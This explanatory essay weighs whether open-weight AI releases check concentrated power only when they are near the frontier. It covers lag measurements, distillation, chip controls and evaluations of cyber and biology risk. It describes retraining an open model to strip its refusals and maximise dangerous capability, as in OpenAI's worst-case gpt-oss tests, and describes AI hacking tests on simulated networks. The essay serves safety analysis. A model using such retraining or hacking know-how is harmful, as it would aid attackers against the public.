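# Whether open-weight AI models check concentrated power only when they are most dangerous to release

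## The claim that openness checks power only at the frontier

Open-weight AI models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Some defenders argue that publishing these models keeps a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. A common objection is that publishing a model has this effect only when the model is close to the best in existence, which is also when it would help criminals most and do the most damage if it escaped control.

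### What a release gives away

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps its weights private sells access instead. Customers send requests to its servers through an app or a programming interface (an API), and the company can log or refuse requests, suspend accounts or retire the model.

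A company that publishes the weights gives up those powers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe the effects in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. More people get access to the model, and they can alter it more deeply, even retraining it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. They can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot see by default what they do with it, and cannot take it back. It can ask hosting sites to stop offering the file, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Restricting who may download the weights does not help much either. Meta tried to limit LLaMA 1 to approved users in March 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode to show how hard such limits are to enforce.

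Open weights alone do not make a model open source. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Free models are also not always cheap to use. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware.

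The frontier means the most capable models at a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Hedlin reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The capability gap is the difference between the best closed and the best open model on the same day.

### What "concentrated power" can mean

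People on both sides of this debate say "concentration of power" and have quite different fears in mind.

One is market dominance, where a few companies supply the AI that everybody else depends on and can set prices and terms. Hrant Kostanyan, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), puts three providers' share of US enterprises' production use of AI through APIs at roughly 88%. (He works at Reflection, an AI company that has campaigned for open weights.)

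A much more serious fear is that a company, or a faction inside a company or government, uses AI to seize political power. Market share is a poor measure of that danger because a small group with one decisive system might need few customers.

Another case is a state that already holds power and uses AI to dominate its citizens or other states. The *Journal of Democracy* article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism."

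In all of these cases, a check on power is anything that limits what the leading company, faction or state can do to others against their will. The checks differ a good deal between cases. A firm that wants its invoices read needs a model that can do that, while a parliament facing a coup needs something else, which may not be a language model at all.

### The argument in four steps

The objection usually turns up in fragments. Laid out in full it runs:

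1. A released model restrains a leader only so far as it can stand in for the leader's own model.
2. The closer a released model is to the frontier, the more harm it enables.
3. So the benefit and the harm of a release peak together.
4. So a release far enough behind the frontier to be safe is too far behind to matter.

"Harm" in step 2 covers mass misuse and uncontrolled deployment. Mass misuse is harm that wide access makes possible, done either by many people or by a few people to many. Uncontrolled deployment means AI systems running where nobody can monitor them, enforce safeguards on them or shut them down.

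The conclusion does not follow from step 3. A painkiller's relief and side effects may both be greatest at the largest dose, but smaller doses can still be useful. The value of a later release depends on how quickly the check on power and the harm each decline behind the frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model released six months behind the frontier kept 70% of the restraining effect of a frontier release and enabled 20% of the harm. Both effects would still be greatest at the frontier, but the later release might be well worth making. If the two figures were swapped, releasing it would be a very bad choice. Step 4 depends on a separate factual claim that the check has almost vanished by the time the harm becomes tolerable, which the first three steps do not supply.

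A second difficulty is that step 1 concerns relative capability, while step 2 largely concerns absolute capability. A released model restrains a leader if it is nearly as good as the leader's, whatever the level of both. Whether it can help somebody make a pathogen depends on what it can do, even if a better model exists elsewhere. The strength of the check and the level of risk can therefore vary separately. When the best models in the world were too weak to do much damage, a release at the frontier gave the full check at little risk. If closed models improve sharply while an open model stays the same, the open model restrains the leaders somewhat less but remains about as useful to somebody trying to make a pathogen.

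"Largely" is needed because harm also depends on what defenders have. If they can use stronger closed models to find and repair weaknesses before an open model reaches attackers, the gap between the closed and open models also affects harm. But a six-month gap that was safe one year may not be safe the next, because a model six months behind the frontier becomes more capable as the frontier advances.

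### From Bostrom to marginal risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he meant chiefly the prompt release of source code and the free publication of ideas. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the state of the art and any one of them is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk had given much the same reason for founding OpenAI.

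A narrow gap between developers also makes safety precautions harder to take. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one in a tight race would lose the lead to someone less careful if it stopped to do the work. The same holds for any safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker. In this account, the narrow gap both checks power and creates the danger, although the danger is a reckless race rather than misuse by the public.

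Bostrom also doubted that openness reliably spreads power even at the frontier. If computing hardware is the scarce input, free algorithms favour those who already have the wealth to buy it. If only one insight is missing, sharing ideas makes it more likely that some small group finds it and takes control of the future. According to Step 1, a released model restrains a leader *only* to the extent that it can replace the leader's own model. Bostrom's cases suggest that even a perfect replacement may not be enough.

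Bostrom also considered a compromise, in which developers are open while AI is weak and close up later. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, favoured something like this in an early email, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) reproduces. He wrote that as AI came nearer, "it will make sense to start being less open." Bostrom objected that a developer who keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Yet the hope of preventing a monopoly was a main reason for openness. This objection is close to step 4, except that it concerns time rather than distance from the frontier.

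This argument may not fully apply to open weights. The blogger Scott Alexander, who criticized OpenAI's original plan to be open, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the plan's critics had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could be their own frontier laboratory. He thinks people who download weights today can use the model but cannot improve on it. That makes a release less frightening than Bostrom's scenario, but presumably also a weaker check on power, since recipients get a copy of one model and not the means to build its successor.

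Kapoor and colleagues moved the debate from races to misuse. Their central idea is marginal risk: the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools, including a web search. Their framework asks an analyst to

- name the threat and who would carry it out,
- establish how large the risk already is without open models,
- describe the defences that already exist,
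- produce evidence of the added risk,
- judge how easily society could defend against it,
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that this does not make those studies wrong. Still, the studies alone do not show that open models add to the danger.

Their two worked examples bear on step 2. For automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low. That judgment dates from February 2024 and has not held up well, since Alexander, writing in August 2026, describes AI systems as very good at hacking and perhaps superhuman. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable, and the models responsible could run on a phone or a laptop. So step 2 is at best a tendency. Some harms need a frontier model, but others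 arrived with small models years ago, and holding back the next frontier release will not undo them.

The framework cannot settle the objection, because it has no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios of AI takeover. They argue that open models can increase competition among businesses that build on AI, but are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing power less concentrated.

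### Two conclusions from one premise

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, accepts step 1 and concludes that the most capable models should be open. His 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, attacks what he calls an unspoken consensus among developers to keep frontier models closed and open only those behind the frontier. OpenAI had just released its open GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its best future models to itself. Brooks argues that this makes everyone rely on a few large firms for capable AI that they cannot inspect, adapt or control. He calls this digital feudalism, in which workers and small businesses "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies."

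Brooks concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent, that it may be impossible to withdraw, and that few firms can pay for a frontier model and then give it away. He would accept outside evaluation before release, but he rejects restrictions based on weak evidence. The factual support for his case, now its weakest part, was his August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

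Brooks's evidence for the benefits of openness suggests that a good part of what he wants from it does not require frontier models. He counts over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, even though these families have mostly trailed the best closed models.

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez start from the same premise but reach a different conclusion. They think regulators would not accept frontier open models, because nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on weights after release. Weaker open models, they write, "would avoid the safety problem, though not resolve the underlying consolidation of power." That single sentence states step 4 about as plainly as anyone has, but they give no argument that a trailing model does nothing to restrain the leaders. They want new public-interest institutions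 that would work at the frontier and share knowledge without always sharing weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the White House was debating how to respond to advanced Chinese open-weight models, and companies feared restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is preserved in Microsoft's copy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI joined within days, and the later list of signatories includes Google but not Anthropic.

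The letter says open weights keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands." Much of its argument does not require open models to be at the frontier. It describes organisations that reserve frontier-scale capability for frontier problems and use cheaper, specialised models for everything else. If they do, step 1 can be true and trailing models can still matter, because they can replace the leader's models for most work. The letter's security argument requires more capable open models, because it says defenders need models comparable to those of attackers who have advanced AI.

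Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried most about authoritarian governments having superior AI, whether or not they publish it, and less about misuse and misalignment, where open weights may carry more risk than closed ones. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

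The two documents have more in common than the dispute around them suggested. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. Amodei grants that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and he agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response to distillation. He disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, with biology as his main counterexample.

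Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the affair, observes that Amodei's proposals matched Anthropic's commercial position. These financial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

Amodei's tests would apply only to models above a fixed level of capability. Alexander finds the resulting position ambiguous because Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If the frontier keeps rising and the lag between closed and open models stays the same, closed models will cross a fixed threshold first and open models will cross it some months later.

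## How far open models trail the frontier

If closed models cross a danger threshold first and open models follow, both halves of the objection depend on the length of the delay. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread is real uncertainty, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

### Lag at release and lag today

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model, then subtract its date from the open model's. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this for major open releases since 2024, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over several years. It dates each open model from the day its weights became public and compares it with the public frontier, meaning closed models that customers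 could already use.

The Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. It was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December, so anyone who could not or would not use a Chinese model was about three months further behind.

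The lag at release measures how long a capability was available only in closed models. A company choosing a model on any given day faces the current lag, which is usually longer because it grows until the next leading open model appears. If a new open leader appeared every six months, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would average about five months.

Raschka's earlier figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

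### Why four months can also be six

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average since January 2023. The average gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

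The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The 90% confidence interval on the earlier figure was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the lag varied widely around its average. For a while in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

The two 2026 figures also look inconsistent with each other. Epoch has elsewhere estimated that the best ECI score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, it would rise 5 points in four months and take more than six months to rise 8. Epoch compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

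Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch recalculates them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. If the open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations, Epoch considers it to have plausibly caught up. This shortens the lag, because an open model that is probably a little worse can count as having caught up, but it doesn't affect the gap in points. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months, close to what 8 points implies.

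Closed models first became better than the best open model six months ago, and clearly better roughly four months ago. Most people who ask how far open models trail probably want the six-month figure.

The gap in points moves around too. Mozilla recorded 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, a few weeks after Kimi K3 came out.

### From months to capability

Time horizons help show how much better a closed model is than an open one, which a lag in months does not measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

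Suppose the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every *d* months, and open models trail by *g* months. The best open model today matches the closed frontier of *g* months ago. Since then the closed frontier has doubled *g*/*d* times, so the ratio of the two time horizons is

closed ÷ open = 2^(*g*/*d*)

If open models lag closed ones by four months and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the best closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the best open model can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would mean tasks 16 times as long (2^4). When the best closed model could handle sixteen-hour tasks, the best open model would manage eight-hour tasks in the first case and one-hour tasks in the second.

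| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | 512 times |

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. In this fit, the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models would therefore manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can, so open models would manage tasks of about seven hours when closed ones manage twelve. The fit also shows open models doubling every 3.9 months, and if both rates lasted, they would catch up in under a year. That is a reason not to rely on the fit as a forecast, and Mozilla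 itself describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction.

The ECI gap suggests a larger ratio. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. An 8-point gap would then mean a time horizon about three times as long (2^(8/5)). The correspondence may have changed since, but two estimates of "about four months" can imply quite different gaps in what the models can do.

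The ratio probably matters more than the lag in months for step 1 of the objection, which concerns whether an open model can stand in for the leader's. The ratio could grow quickly. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that leading companies can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. Ho thinks the gains are barely noticeable now but will probably become noticeable within a few years. If they shortened the doubling time, open models could become much poorer substitutes while staying four months behind.

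### Public tests and private ones

Open models tend to do better on tests that their developers can see. One independent analysis in 2026 compared nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. Across about 110 such measurements, open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

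The obvious explanation is that open developers train harder towards public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch suspects the first of these and lists it among the reasons why its own estimate may be too low. (Another is that companies do not always release their most capable models, so no public index can include them.)

Hosting may account for part of the difference. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. Bugs at those companies can make a model perform worse than it should, which would inflate the lag mainly on private tests. Some of the private tests were also not fully private, and the known leaks favoured closed models. Because of these effects, which the analysis did not quantify, the true ratio between private and public lags may be smaller than two, although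 it would be surprising if the whole difference disappeared.

Scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a separate measure from the one Raschka used, support the same conclusion. By Mozilla's account, the best open model was three points behind the leader on 1 September. Around the start of November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of the test, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Late that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The old and new scores are on different scales, and part of the change comes from Fable 5.2 being a better model than September's leader. Still, the three-point figure now seems to have understated how far open models trailed.

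The lag also depends on the type of work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects open models to stay closest in coding, because developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. Mozilla's comparisons from the summer fit this pattern. Kimi K3 came first in a blind vote on website code and scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Developers ran most of these tests themselves, so small differences mean little.

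Open models trail the frontier by about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning based on furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

Anyone limited to their own hardware is further behind, because most of the open models that set the headline lag are too large for a single server or graphics processor. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten index points below the top, and the best for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below.

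Researchers disagree about the trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, one company makes an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues tested each era's models on that era's benchmarks and found that open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

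This can be true while the gap at the frontier grows. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first model of each era, whereas the comparison of public and private tests follows the closed frontier as it advances. Open developers could be copying each breakthrough faster even as closed models improve a great deal in the meantime. A trend across three eras, with benchmarks chosen partly by taste, is also weak evidence for a forecast.

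In February 2026, Lambert, who builds and advocates for open models, estimated the gap at about six months and called it steady. He thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely in the future. That seems about right for general ability, with a shorter lag just after a strong open release and a longer one on tests that developers cannot prepare for.

### What keeps open models close

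Most open developers have far less computing power than frontier developers, so they might be expected to trail much further than they do. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined.

Developers of open models follow the frontier partly by training with less computing power. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power behind o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess. Published research helps every developer, and a company that goes second also knows that the result is possible. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein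 structures, within seven months of its release. Lambert adds that Chinese developers deliberately share ideas and build on each other's models.

Ho supposes that a rival copying a closed model would still need about three months for the training run, even if it knew the method on the day the model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 at release, so Moonshot had probably done much of the work before Fable 5.1 appeared. Copying also helps the leading companies, which can read open developers' papers and use their models.

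The most disputed explanation is distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, from which reporters concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems.

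That the practice is common does not settle how much it contributes. Ho's tentative estimate is that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One of his examples is the distillation of R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

- The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3% for R1 itself. On graduate-level science questions it scored 62.1%, against 71.5%.
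- The version with 1.5 billion parameters still managed 83.9% in mathematics but fell to 33.8% in science.

Distillation can transfer a narrow skill to a small model quite cheaply, but it transfers broad knowledge less well. This may be one reason open models look better on popular benchmarks than elsewhere. Ho estimates that distillation would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not remove it.

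Lambert thinks distillation explains a large part of how open models have caught up in the past. He expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. Ho agrees that open developers will probably have to do much of that training themselves.

Tighter safeguards now offer a partial test of how much open models depend on distillation. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that better defences against distillation were part of the cause. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models because it found OpenAI's and Anthropic's harder to distil. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months after Anthropic published its count of suspect exchanges, and it trailed the frontier by 64 days, the shortest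 lag at release that Raschka gives. The evidence so far suggests that distillation helps a good deal but doesn't fully explain how closely open models follow the frontier.

### What could push them back

Ho notes that leading companies might keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave open developers with nothing to distil from. Those developers would also have less to study when trying to work out how a new model was made.

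Chips are the more immediate constraint. Chinese developers had been able to rent computing power in other countries, which let them use advanced American chips without importing them. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence once the capacity available to Chinese companies passes a threshold, which GSMinfo gives as the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot trains on rented computing power, much of it overseas. According to The Business Times' sources, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses foreign access entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

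As a rough estimate using Raschka's method, the lag would reach about ten months if nobody published a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro before July 2027. Other developers will probably publish one sooner, so this is closer to a bad case than a prediction. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, but it does not explain how it got that figure. The reports of these delays also all rely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe.

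The last threat is that developers with good models stop publishing the weights. Meta did more than any other American company to establish open weights, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 calling them the path forward. But Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was available only through an API. Alibaba kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. By late November 2026, Google had not followed up the open Gemma 4 models it released in April.

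Companies also switch from closed to open models. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek succeeded, and it cited that success when it opened its own. In the last two months of 2026, Amazon released Ergo and the French company Mistral released Large 4, both as open weights. Ho attributes these reversals to business incentives, government strategy and the beliefs of chief executives. All three can change much faster than the supply of chips, and the measured lag changes with them. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro behind an API, the open frontier would have been further behind on 3 December even though the technology was the same.

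## How harm from a release depends on how far it trails

Step 2 of the objection holds that a release enables more harm the closer the model is to the frontier. On any single day this is close to a truism, at least for harms that need a capable model, since the better of two models can help an attacker with more. But a model's lag in months is a poor guide to harm over a longer period, because it doesn't directly measure the things harm depends on. These are what the model can do, how much that adds to what attackers could already get, and how much progress society has made in building defences.

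### Why a fixed lag gives no fixed safety

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking skills of advanced AI models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that usually take an expert with ten or more years of experience. An open model released a year behind the frontier in 2024 therefore had roughly an apprentice's skill, while one released with the same lag in 2026 could do some of the expert's work, which makes it much riskier to release.

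Keeping open models *g* months behind the frontier therefore delays any given danger by only *g* months. Keeping them below a dangerous level permanently would require lengthening the lag by a month every month.

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds, depends instead on how far the new model is ahead of the open models people already have. When Amazon published Ergo, the somewhat stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been free to download for almost four weeks, so on general ability Ergo gave a criminal very little that was new. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, Ergo might have set a new record for open models and added a good deal more risk with the same lag.

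Developers can abuse this reasoning, because each can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. If ten releases in a row are each 10% more useful to an attacker than the one before, the tenth is 2.6 times as useful as the model released before the first.

Adaptation time is how long society needs to build defences against a capability after it first appears. Call it *D*. If *D* is no longer than the lag, the defences are ready when the open model arrives. If *D* is longer, people are exposed for

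*D* − *g* months.

With a four-month lag, a defence that takes six weeks is ready in time, but one that takes three years leaves people exposed for 32 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, treats the lag in much the same way, as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Defenders cannot start preparing without that access or at least a warning. A company that keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself may therefore lengthen the lag without giving anyone else time to prepare.

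### What tests of open models have found

AISI tested two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

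AISI also ran a longer test on a simulated company network of about twenty machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally through most of 2025.

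That range understates how far V4-Pro trails. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of cyber capability. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and the networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which a determined attacker would do.

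Price also affects the harm, which Step 2 leaves out. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put V4-Pro's cost at $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5's at $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget who waited five months for the open model could make far more attempts. For mass misuse, where someone tries thousands of targets and needs only a few to be careless, a cheap model that arrives late may do more damage than an expensive one at the frontier.

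The tests came too early to show whether open models would quickly match the largest recent advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. If open models lagged by four to seven months, one would have reached that level between August and November.

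AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a benchmark built from 41 vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels of exploitation. A lag measured on routine tasks may understate how far a model trails in the capabilities that matter most.

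OpenAI ran a different kind of test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because anybody can retrain an open model, OpenAI's researchers tried to make theirs as dangerous as they could (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained it on threat-related biology tasks, with web access, and separately on hacking exercises. The retrained model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier and had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better than other open models in biology, but not by enough to substantially advance what open models could do.

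OpenAI had checked both absolute capability and marginal risk and found both acceptable. That result depended heavily on the date. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat a new closed system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology as a precaution. The comparison that reassured OpenAI about gpt-oss would not have applied to an open model as capable as ChatGPT agent, even one released after the same four-month delay. The researchers could also use only the retraining methods of 2025, while people who have the weights can apply better methods invented later.

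None of this shows how much a model helps a person working in a laboratory. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and on troubleshooting laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead tested people, randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. The novices' laboratory tasks together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The trial's primary result was that 5.2% of the group with language models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The difference is small enough that it could easily be chance.

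This null result does not rule out a real benefit. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but open models have since overtaken those on general ability, and it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

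### Defences that take weeks and defences that take years

A short lag is easiest to defend for software flaws, because developers can patch them. Researchers at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web. Another firm, Wiz, found them separately. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, PHP's developers shipped emergency patches on 21 October 2026. Attempts to exploit the flaws still surged, and some organisations took their sites offline.

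Once somebody reports a flaw, developers can often write a patch within days or weeks, so four months is enough time for that step. Finding the flaw may take longer. METR published a time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about four months before the PHP patches. Website owners also have to install a patch before it protects them, and some take years. If an open model had arrived four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, many websites would still have been vulnerable.

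Encryption takes much longer to replace. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) considered the attack completely impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

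In a potentially more serious case, three US government bodies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption already in use. The officials did not name the encryption and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to the new standards, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

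On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them more quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that this assurance seems to cover only the published lattice work, not the private disclosures. He also relays claims that researchers have broken a widely used form of encryption, at least in the technical sense, but no official has confirmed these claims.

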